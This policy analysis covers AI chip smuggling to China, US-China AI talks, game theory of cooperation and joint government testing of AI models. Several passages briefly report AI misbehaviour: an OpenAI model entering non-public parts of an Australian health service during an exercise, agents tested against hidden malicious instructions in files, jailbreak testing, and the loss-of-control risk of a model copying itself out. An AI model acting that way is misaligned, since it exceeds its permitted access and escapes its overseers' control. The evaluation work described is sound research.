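The combined median estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total AI computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment through a front company, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of it to China. The other involves Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could locate about 86,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. The assumed detection rate is also based partly on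 an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. The think tank CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and both Epoch AI and the newsletter ChinaTalk built on its work. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites six news outlets that separately reported large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI also counts some of the cases they reported.

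Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Two countries' figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods in transit, but this gap is large and appears where smuggling would be expected to show up. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records for diverted chips and thinks its count almost certainly understates the total.

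Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". The admission is credible because it is against his company's interest, but it doesn't show whether the number of smuggled chips is closer to 290,000 or 1.6 million. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, discusses how the chips may have reached China and in what numbers, which the hearing left unanswered.

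In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he did not believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. He said he had not suspected Megaspeed and that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has a commercial reason to say so, since the alternative is to turn customers away. But a seller often can't see what happens after the second or third resale, and governments can.

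### What the controls have denied China

Smuggling has not closed the gap in computing power. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. In November 2026 it put the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

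| AI computing power | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 |
| Publicly alleged diversions, 2024–25 | about 282,000 |
| Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggling to the end of 2025 | 660,000 |
| Colossus 2, as the 7% comparison implies | about 1.2 million |

The Horinger figure comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which draws on satellite images, company statements and a model of cooling equipment. Comparing two sites reveals little about national totals, because a country can spread its chips over many smaller buildings. But Horinger's capacity does give a sense of what smuggling adds, since the median estimate for smuggled chips is about eight times as large.

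Huawei's chips are the main test of domestic substitution. Epoch AI expects the company to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia is likely to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, a combined gap of about 99 to 1. If China smuggled in ten times its own supply of this memory, Huawei's output would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

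These forecasts assume that the controls stay in place and that Chinese manufacturing develops as expected. Huawei still uses 5 to 7 nanometre-class processes and plans to introduce its first AI chip with a new stacked design in 2030. There is less public evidence about Chinese chipmaking tools, but ASML's continued sales to China suggest that Chinese factories still need foreign machines.

According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese firms had largely overcome the American curbs. He had an interest in saying so, and the production figures contradict him on quantity. He also said that Chinese models rival American ones, which is harder to dismiss because developers with fewer chips can still build good models by using those chips more efficiently or by renting chips abroad for training.

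The chip controls have also raised prices. Smugglers can charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and in one case about $50 million of hardware sold for $103 million. But the controls have done little to establish a norm against the trade in China, where selling these chips is legal.

### China without the chip controls

Without the controls, Chinese companies could have bought Nvidia's newest chips openly and in much larger numbers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exports of three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. A full ban on such chips would therefore delay China by roughly that long. The US government has chosen to accept a shorter delay. Since January 2026 it has considered licences for these chips on several conditions, including that total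 shipments to China stay below half of equivalent American shipments, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

Some of China's chip shortage is its own decision, which complicates the comparison. In 2025 Washington lifted its restrictions on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, and China then restricted imports of it, presumably to give Huawei customers. American controls probably strengthened the case for that policy, but China might have favoured its own suppliers anyway.

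Nvidia bore part of the cost. In one quarter of 2025 it sold no H20 chips in China, and its total H20 sales fell by $4 billion. Its data centre computing revenue for that quarter was still $33.8 billion, 1% less than in the previous quarter and 50% more than a year earlier, because other customers were eager to buy. Nvidia could lose more if Chinese customers get used to Huawei's products and don't come back, but quarterly accounts can't show that.

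A consensus regime would have added little control over supply. The blocked Wassenaar text would have covered the H100, but members could still have licensed sales to China, and the countries through which chips seem to leak, including Singapore and Malaysia, are not members. Washington's November 2026 rule covers both and three other countries, though Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't give the evidence against each country.

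### What no replacement supplies

In the Supermicro case, American officials put shipments to the front company on hold long before the indictment made their suspicions public. Wassenaar's notices about refused exports are meant to pass on such warnings, and no replacement has a comparable record across all its members.

Authorities also have to use a shared record for it to help. The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) found that direct EU exports of priority goods had largely stopped, but that member states did not make full use of the Commission's information systems. Enforcement varied so much that traders could choose the most lenient national authority. If 27 governments bound by the same law have this problem, a looser group will probably have it too.

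The replacements also include fewer of the countries that matter for transit. India, Türkiye, Mexico and South Africa belong to Wassenaar but not to the coalition against Russia. Their Wassenaar membership didn't stop rerouting, but it gives them a stake in the control lists and their specialists a regular reason to meet those of other governments. US licence requirements apply to companies in Malaysia and Thailand, but neither government has a say in them.

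The regimes have also helped weaker authorities through outreach visits and the exchange of good practice, work that SIPRI found continuing even in 2022. In 2023 the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Strategic Challenge* examined 31 countries in connection with supplies to Russia. The institute had already classified every country that played a part as a possible supplier or transit point, so governments could have known where help or pressure was likely to be needed. Many of the 31 had strong control systems on paper but lacked the will to use them against Russia, which training cannot provide. But an understaffed customs office that wants to stop a shipment of servers needs trained inspectors and a foreign colleague who will tell it whether the buyer is real.

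## When states share only some of their fears about AI

The coalition that restricted exports to Russia agreed on its target, but governments that want to coordinate on AI have only a *partly shared threat perception*. They agree that some dangers are serious but disagree about others, or they agree about a danger but disagree about who poses it. Washington and Beijing may both fear that a terrorist will use an AI model to make a biological weapon, but each also fears that the other will use AI to win a war.

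To deny exports jointly, governments have to agree on the target, but they may need much less in common to choose a method for testing AI models or to guard their own model weights, depending on which fears they share.

### Four fears

Misuse by criminals and terrorists worries all the main governments. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for testing advanced models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Xi told Trump that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese readout described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan 2026). The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, also lists weapons and cyberattacks among the main risks. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to stress crime and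 national security. India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 list malicious uses, with deepfakes prominent among them.

Governments disagree about who misuses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An agreement against terrorists and criminal gangs therefore covers the undisputed part of the problem but leaves out hackers who work for a state.

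*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts in ways its operators can't oversee or correct. The EU's code, India's guidelines and Chinese officials all name it as a risk, and the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, said in October 2025 that his service was considering it. The American position is less settled. Bessent wants to discuss human oversight with China, but on the morning of the September summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts this with Xi's promise hours later to keep AI "always under human control".

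Even governments that use the same phrase may mean different things by it. A rule that a person must approve a missile launch does not address the risk of a model copying itself out of its developer's computers. Governments also differ over remedies. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks, while Trump told the UN that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

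States that have AI models worth stealing worry about theft. The American plan calls for agencies to help developers guard against hackers and insiders, and companies that sign the EU's code promise to secure their most capable models. Britain published a voluntary cybersecurity code for AI in January 2025. India has no leading AI developer, and its guidelines do not treat theft as a separate risk category.

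China has moved towards guarding its own technology. In October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that these would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure. The commerce ministry also gave misuse as a reason, including systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the draft exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, as well as technology already published as open source. China would control the transfer of a model but not its remote use, whereas the American order of June 2026 restricted both.

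Rival governments can't share a fear of each other's military advantage, because each wants the advantage the other fears. Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China in AI, while China wants the United States to loosen its chip controls. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 treats AI as a way to make British forces more lethal, and the EU's AI Act excludes military systems. Even governments that share this fear in general have different rivals in mind. India, for example, has more reason to worry about China and Pakistan than about the United States.

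### What has come of the US-China talks

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed under Trump. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the two sides discussed a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Bessent said Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI.

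The next exchange took place in September as part of trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The officials discussing AI safety were also bargaining over tariffs and minerals. This arrangement helped start the talks, but it also makes it easier for either government to treat safety as another concession.

During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes both announcements. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump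 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The plans have little substance. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they review advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). China's public summary did not mention this. Neither government has said who will staff the incident channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what the other side should do after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

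An incident described in the same article shows why a threshold for giving notice matters. OpenAI said that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. If a model did the same to a Chinese government service, Beijing could easily take it for an American attack. Christopher LaRoche warns of such misreadings in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and notes that the two governments have no shared criteria for when to notify each other.

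Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither side has explained how this would work. The promise is also easy to make, because a general who approves an AI system's plan in ten seconds would count as "involved". As of 5 December, there were no reports that the AI dialogue had held a separate session in November.

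At the UN Security Council in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that governments start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally create a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with the alert system. This is understandable because a warning channel requires neither government to give anything up, but it is therefore not yet clear from the talks how much the two will do about the fears they share.

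### Three games

Game theory helps explain why some kinds of cooperation need broader agreement than others. Each cell in the tables below gives state A's payoff, then state B's. The numbers are invented, and mostly their ranking matters.

In the first game, two sellers are deciding whether to deny a product to a third state they both consider dangerous.

| Export denial | B controls | B sells |
|---|---|---|
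| **A controls** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A sells** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B controls its exports, A gets 4 by selling and 3 by controlling. If B sells, A gets 1 by selling and 0 by controlling. A does better by selling either way, and so does B. Each therefore ends up with 1, although each would get 3 if both controlled their exports.

Repetition can rescue them. Suppose the sellers face this choice every year and each will sell for ever once the other has done so. A seller that cheats gains 1 this year (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). If it values each year's payoff at a fraction *d* of the previous year's, cheating costs it more than it gains when

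2*d* ÷ (1 − *d*) > 1, which means *d* > 1/3.

Most governments are more patient than that, but the threat works only if each can see what the other sells. Wassenaar's members can partly do this through the notices they exchange.

Repeated interaction doesn't help if only A fears the buyer. Suppose B gets 0 when both states control exports, because it gives up sales and gains no security. B then prefers that both sell, so A can't deter B from selling by threatening to sell as well. European reluctance to join an alliance against China resembles this problem more than it resembles cheating.

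The next game concerns protecting one's own models from theft.

| Weight protection | B protects | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects** | 3, 3 | 3, 1 |
| **A does not** | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |

A gets 3 by protecting its models and 1 by leaving them exposed, whatever B does. A needs no agreement or promise from B, and B can't veto its decision.

In the last game, two states both want a common method for testing AI models, but each prefers its own.

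| Common test method | B uses A's method | B uses B's method |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's method** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses B's method** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

Once both states use the same method, neither gains by switching, because its payoff would drop to 1. No one therefore has to police the agreement. The difficulty is choosing the method. Stein illustrated this kind of problem with radio stations that interfere with each other.

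If the states don't talk, the outcome can be poor. In the equilibrium where each chooses at random, each picks its own method two-thirds of the time. Their choices then match only 4 times in 9, and each gets 5/3 on average, less than the 2 it would get by accepting the other's method. If the payoffs are right, a mediocre common test is therefore better for both than a long dispute over the best one.

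### Does AI safety need less unanimity than export denial?

The argument has three premises. Export denial fails if one capable seller refuses to join. A state gains by protecting its own models whatever others do. Any two states that adopt the same test gain from it, even if a third stays out. If these hold, governments can begin work on testing and weight security in small groups, without waiting for a consensus that one member could block. Each premise is weaker than it appears in the game-theoretic models.

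Export denial can sometimes work without every seller. The payoffs are based on B being able to replace what A withholds. B can do this with ball bearings, but not with the most advanced AI chips, because they have few suppliers. The contrast with AI safety therefore holds for goods with many suppliers but is much smaller for goods with few.

The premise about protection assumes that a state cares only about its own models. This is right if it fears losing a commercial or military lead. But a terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one capable model, and will steal whichever is easiest to steal. If A protects its models and B has equally capable ones behind a weak lock, A has paid for security and the terrorist still gets a model. The payoffs then look more like this:

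| Weight protection against terrorists | B protects | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **A does not** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now gains from protecting its models only if B protects its own. Both would like to end up at 3, and neither has a reason to cheat once there, but each needs to be confident that the other will protect its models. Acting alone therefore achieves least against the fear that governments share most widely. Every state with a comparable model has to take part, though there are far fewer than 42 such states.

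A state that steals AI models loses when others protect theirs, so it has a reason to argue for weak common standards or to delay them. But it can't stop another government from securing its own companies, so its objection matters much less than Russia's veto over a control list. The greater risk is letting such a state into the group, because it could use detailed descriptions of security measures to get around them. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online for commercial gain, and American officials later accused China of breaking the promise. Governments that share security methods will probably want to choose their partners, whereas an export control regime is stronger when it includes every seller.

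Openly released weights are a harder problem because some states don't see the spread of capable models as a threat, or they fear concentration more. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, including Pakistan, and pitched it to developing countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told the same meeting that safeguards on closed American models had stopped his team from using them against a cyberattack. He said the team had used an open Chinese model instead.

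China and the West aren't neatly divided over open-weight models. The American plan of 2025 also encourages them. The declaration at the Paris AI summit that February endorsed open-source AI, and China and India signed it while the United States and Britain did not. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, find no common standard for when a developer may release weights, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They also stress that users can cheaply remove a published model's safeguards.

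If B's companies publish a model as capable as A's, A's weight security cannot keep that capability from terrorists. It still protects any lead A has in models better than the published ones. In 2024 Epoch AI put open models 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task, and Özcan and colleagues thought the gap had since narrowed. On this view, weight security mostly delays the spread of capabilities. A state that publishes its models can still share an interest in protecting unreleased ones. China's October draft, which exempts published technology and restricts some of the rest, suggests that Beijing sees it that way.

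The premise about testing is weakest for rivals. A test for dangerous capabilities shows what a model can do, so a government that sees a rival's results learns how far ahead or behind that rival is. Suppose matching methods means exchanging results, and that this lowers each state's payoff by 2. The payoffs of 3 and 2 for a common method then fall to 1 and 0. Each state still gets 1 by going its own way, so neither gains from a common method. States can avoid most of this loss by agreeing on a method and keeping their results to themselves, but then neither can check that the other ran the test honestly.

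A common testing method is also of little use if states want to test for different things. China's 2023 rules on generative AI concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, according to Özcan and colleagues. Washington has no use for a shared test of political content. Tests for help with biological weapons are more promising, because every government has a reason to want them. Allies with similar fears face fewer of these difficulties, and some of them already have a network of government testing institutes.

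The argument therefore holds in a narrower form. Small groups can start work on testing models and securing their weights without a potential objector's consent, which is an advantage over a common control list. But to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, they eventually need the cooperation of every state whose companies can build or publish models with those capabilities, including China.

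### What rivals could safely share

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the 1960s the United States let the Soviet Union know about permissive action links, the coded locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States was safer if a rogue Soviet officer couldn't launch a missile, and knowing that such locks existed didn't help anyone defeat them. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (Ding, 2024) argues that governments can share a simple device as a general idea, but sharing a complex one requires their engineers to work closely together, which takes more trust and exposes more secrets. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together on securing nuclear material in the 1990s, until American allegations of Chinese spying ended the exchange.

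Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They ask whether joint research might advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or help a rival do harm. They conclude that two areas, verification and shared protocols, may be suitable. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as that a model passed a certain test, without seeing the system's secrets. Shared protocols include agreed steps for running a test or reporting an incident.

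Verification and a reporting protocol would both fill gaps in the present talks. Verification would let two states trust each other's results without exchanging model weights, though most of the methods are still experimental. A reporting protocol would specify what each side should report through the US-China incident channel, and it would reveal almost nothing about either side's models. Joint work on tests for dangerous capabilities looks much riskier, because writing a good test for hacking skill requires knowing a good deal about hacking.

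Researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, reached a similar view in the Singapore Consensus of May 2025. They compared AI developers to competing aircraft manufacturers, which share safety information because every crash hurts all of them. The comparison fits accidents better than military rivalry. Aircraft makers don't usually suspect each other of wanting to crash planes, but research that makes a model follow instructions reliably would also make the model a better weapon.

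Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting smaller still, with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow even those. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. An official who has exchanged routine messages with a counterpart for a year is more likely to believe one that reports an accident.

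## Agreeing on how to test AI models

The United States has got much further with its partners than with China in agreeing on how to test AI models. In November 2024 ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Each takes part through a public body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute or the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. China and India are not members.

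The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The members also want different things from the Network. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, lists an American aim to "counter authoritarian influence", so Washington is unlikely to invite China.

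### Three joint exercises

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the same tests on Llama-3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that on a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore measured 89.9% correct answers, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The institutes exchanged code and records, and traced the differences to how their software picked the answer out of the model's text and how long they let the model reason before cutting it off. After they corrected for this, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

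Another gap came from the testers' choice of instructions. On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the same model scored 82.7 when the Americans tested it, 77.5 when Singapore did and 73.3 when Britain did. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent time refining their instructions, while the other two used basic ones. More effort by the tester can therefore raise a model's score by almost ten points. This matters little for a reading test, but on a test of hacking skill it could determine whether a model looks dangerous.

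*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the next exercise, which Singapore led in 2025. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages to see whether the models' safeguards held outside English. The prompts covered crime, privacy, intellectual property and *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. People judged 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's, and results in most languages were slightly worse than in English.

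The more useful findings concerned the scoring. A third AI model graded every answer, and speakers of each language then graded them again. The AI judge and the people disagreed more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese. When they disagreed, it was usually because the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful information, and the AI judge had accepted the answer. Canada's institute found a different problem in a prompt about copying that involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965 and his copyright in Canada expired at the start of 2016, so the request was lawful there and the item no longer tested for misuse.

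In July 2025 the Network published an exercise on AI agents, which use tools such as browsers and email to carry out tasks. The United States did not take part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two models behaved safely in about 46% and 23% of tasks. The AI judges disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

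The results in Farsi show how weak ability can look like caution in a test. When a file contained a hidden malicious instruction, the agents were less likely to follow it in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspects that the agents couldn't carry it out, and expects them to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

Britain led a separate strand on hacking. Its institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two published models on 119 practice tasks, and each then varied one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text a model could use produced almost no extra successes. More randomness in the answers hurt one model but not the other. The choice of tasks mattered most. Agents also ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing files,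 on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. An institute that doesn't check for these faults may underestimate what a model can do.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, compared the members' roles across the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise always ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs, although both contributed translations and analysis, and Kenya designed some of the tasks. The researchers could not tell whether the two countries chose this role. They found no joint exercise published after July 2025. But some work has continued in pairs. The Singaporean and Korean institutes followed up the agent exercise with 12 routine office and web tasks in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026).

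### What the members have agreed

The Network turned these lessons into general principles in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of consensus. Evaluators should decide in advance what they are testing for, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, check their results for faults and state how uncertain they are. They should also consider different languages and write headline findings that policymakers can understand.

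In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a longer guide, *Best Practice*. Much of its advice would have helped in the exercises. *Best Practice* says that evaluators who look for the best instructions for a model should use one set of questions for the search and another for the reported results, so that they don't tune the instructions to the questions they report on. It also recommends comparing an AI judge with human graders on a sample, and recording whether the model's safeguards were on.

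The guide covers only existing automated evaluations. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also leaves out how to interpret results. An institute can follow every recommendation, find that a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and still have no agreed basis for calling the model safe or dangerous.

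The principles and the guide set no common danger thresholds. Neither obliges a member to test any model, share its findings with the others or act on a result. Members did share results in the exercises, but mostly for models whose weights anyone could download, and the later reports conceal which model got which score.

The Network has probably avoided a stall largely because it decides little. A Wassenaar member that accepts a control on quantum computers gives up sales, while an institute that accepts advice to repeat its tests only pays for more computing. When members disagree, the Network can leave the question open. Participants in San Diego could not agree on how flexible a report template should be or on what evaluators should share, so the February principles list both as open questions. A regime that produces a single list has no similar way to publish its disagreements and carry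 on.

The Network's loose structure also helps, because a member that dislikes a project can stay out, as the United States did in the agent exercise, while the others go ahead. Judging by the earlier payoff tables, states also have little reason to break a rule like a shared testing method.

A common danger threshold would be much harder to agree on. It would burden whichever developers crossed it first, and most of the leading developers are American. The US government also keeps its own threshold secret, so it could not easily include that threshold in a shared public document. The Network's smooth record is therefore weak evidence that its members could agree on a common one.

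### Routes that don't need ten members

Britain and the United States began testing unreleased models together in 2024. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, counts their joint test of Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the first real signs of cooperation between institutes. The test went beyond the Network's exercises because the two governments examined a commercial model before its release, but Anthropic had volunteered. Hersey already noted doubts about whether Britain would ever require developers to submit their models, and about the future of the American institute.

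The EU can compel developers to take part in testing. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office test the model if that information isn't enough to tell whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole. The Office can demand access through the developer's interface or by other means, including source code, and it can appoint outside experts. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026.

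No government can veto an evaluation under Article 92, because the Office only has to consult the board of member states. The Office can also evaluate models that American companies offer in Europe. It has some experience with testing. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that the Office was one of the three members that ran the hacking tests. But the Act assigns the heaviest duties mainly according to how much computation was used to train a model, and presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold is public, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

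The United States chose a voluntary system with a secret threshold. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two models. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). EDUCAUSE Review's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for up to 90 days. The industry objected that this would slow down its products.

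The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), agencies had until 1 August to build a classified process for measuring a model's hacking ability and setting the threshold. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order disclaims any power to license models or approve them before release.

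Secrecy makes it harder for developers to stay just below a threshold and for adversaries to learn what worries the NSA. It could also let the government widen or narrow the scope of its reviews without telling the public, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released that either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes strengthening the order so that claims about AI depend less on "institutional faith" and more on evidence that others can verify.

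| Route | Must developers take part? | Who sets the danger threshold? | Who sees the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network exercises | No | Nobody | The public, mostly without the names of the models |
| British and American joint tests | No | Each government for itself | Both governments and the developer, with a public summary |
| EU AI Office | Yes, if they offer models in the EU | EU law, by size of training run | The Commission |
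| US executive order | No | The director of the NSA, in secret | The US government, and others where it sees fit |

None of these routes requires one government to accept or even read another's test results. A developer that sells worldwide may face several rounds of tests, and a state without access to the model has to rely on what others choose to publish.

### Recognising each other's tests

The American licence exception for countries with equivalent controls could be a template for connecting these systems. Governments could similarly agree on *mutual recognition of evaluations*, under which each state accepts results from the other's institute as if its own had produced them, provided the tests follow an agreed method.

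Each state would recognise the result but decide for itself what to do about it. A state could also recognise tests in one field, such as hacking, and not in another, such as biology, just as the licence exception applies item by item.

Governments already agree on how to test chemicals. Under a 1981 decision of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, members accept each other's safety data if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and rules of good practice. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical. Under the Common Criteria, a similar arrangement for the security of computer products, members must accept each other's certificates only up to a fairly modest level of scrutiny. Governments seem to prefer their own experts when national security is at stake, so an agreement on AI might begin with ordinary reliability tests and cover tests for the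 most dangerous capabilities last.

The agreed method would need to be much more precise than the Network's guide. The exercises show that it would have to specify how many attempts the model gets, how hard testers must try to bring out its abilities, how they check the environment for faults and how they grade answers. Hacking tests now usually involve agents, which the guide excludes. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members who met in Seoul in July intend to turn to agents next.

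### One model, two verdicts

Suppose a company in state B develops a model that is good at hacking, and institutes in states A and B test it on the same 100 tasks. Each government has said it will require extra safeguards if a model can solve half of them. B's institute reports 30% and A's reports 58%. Officials in A call the model dangerous, and officials in B call A's institute alarmist.

In fact the model behaved identically in both laboratories. The institutes counted different things:

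| Tasks | Chance of success per attempt | Successes expected from one attempt at each | Tasks solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 easy | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 40 middling | 25% | 10 | 38 |
| 40 hard | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| **All 100** | | **30** | **58** |

A model that solves a task a quarter of the time has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Real models often solve a task on some attempts and fail on others. In the hacking exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, one model did so on 45 of 79 tasks.

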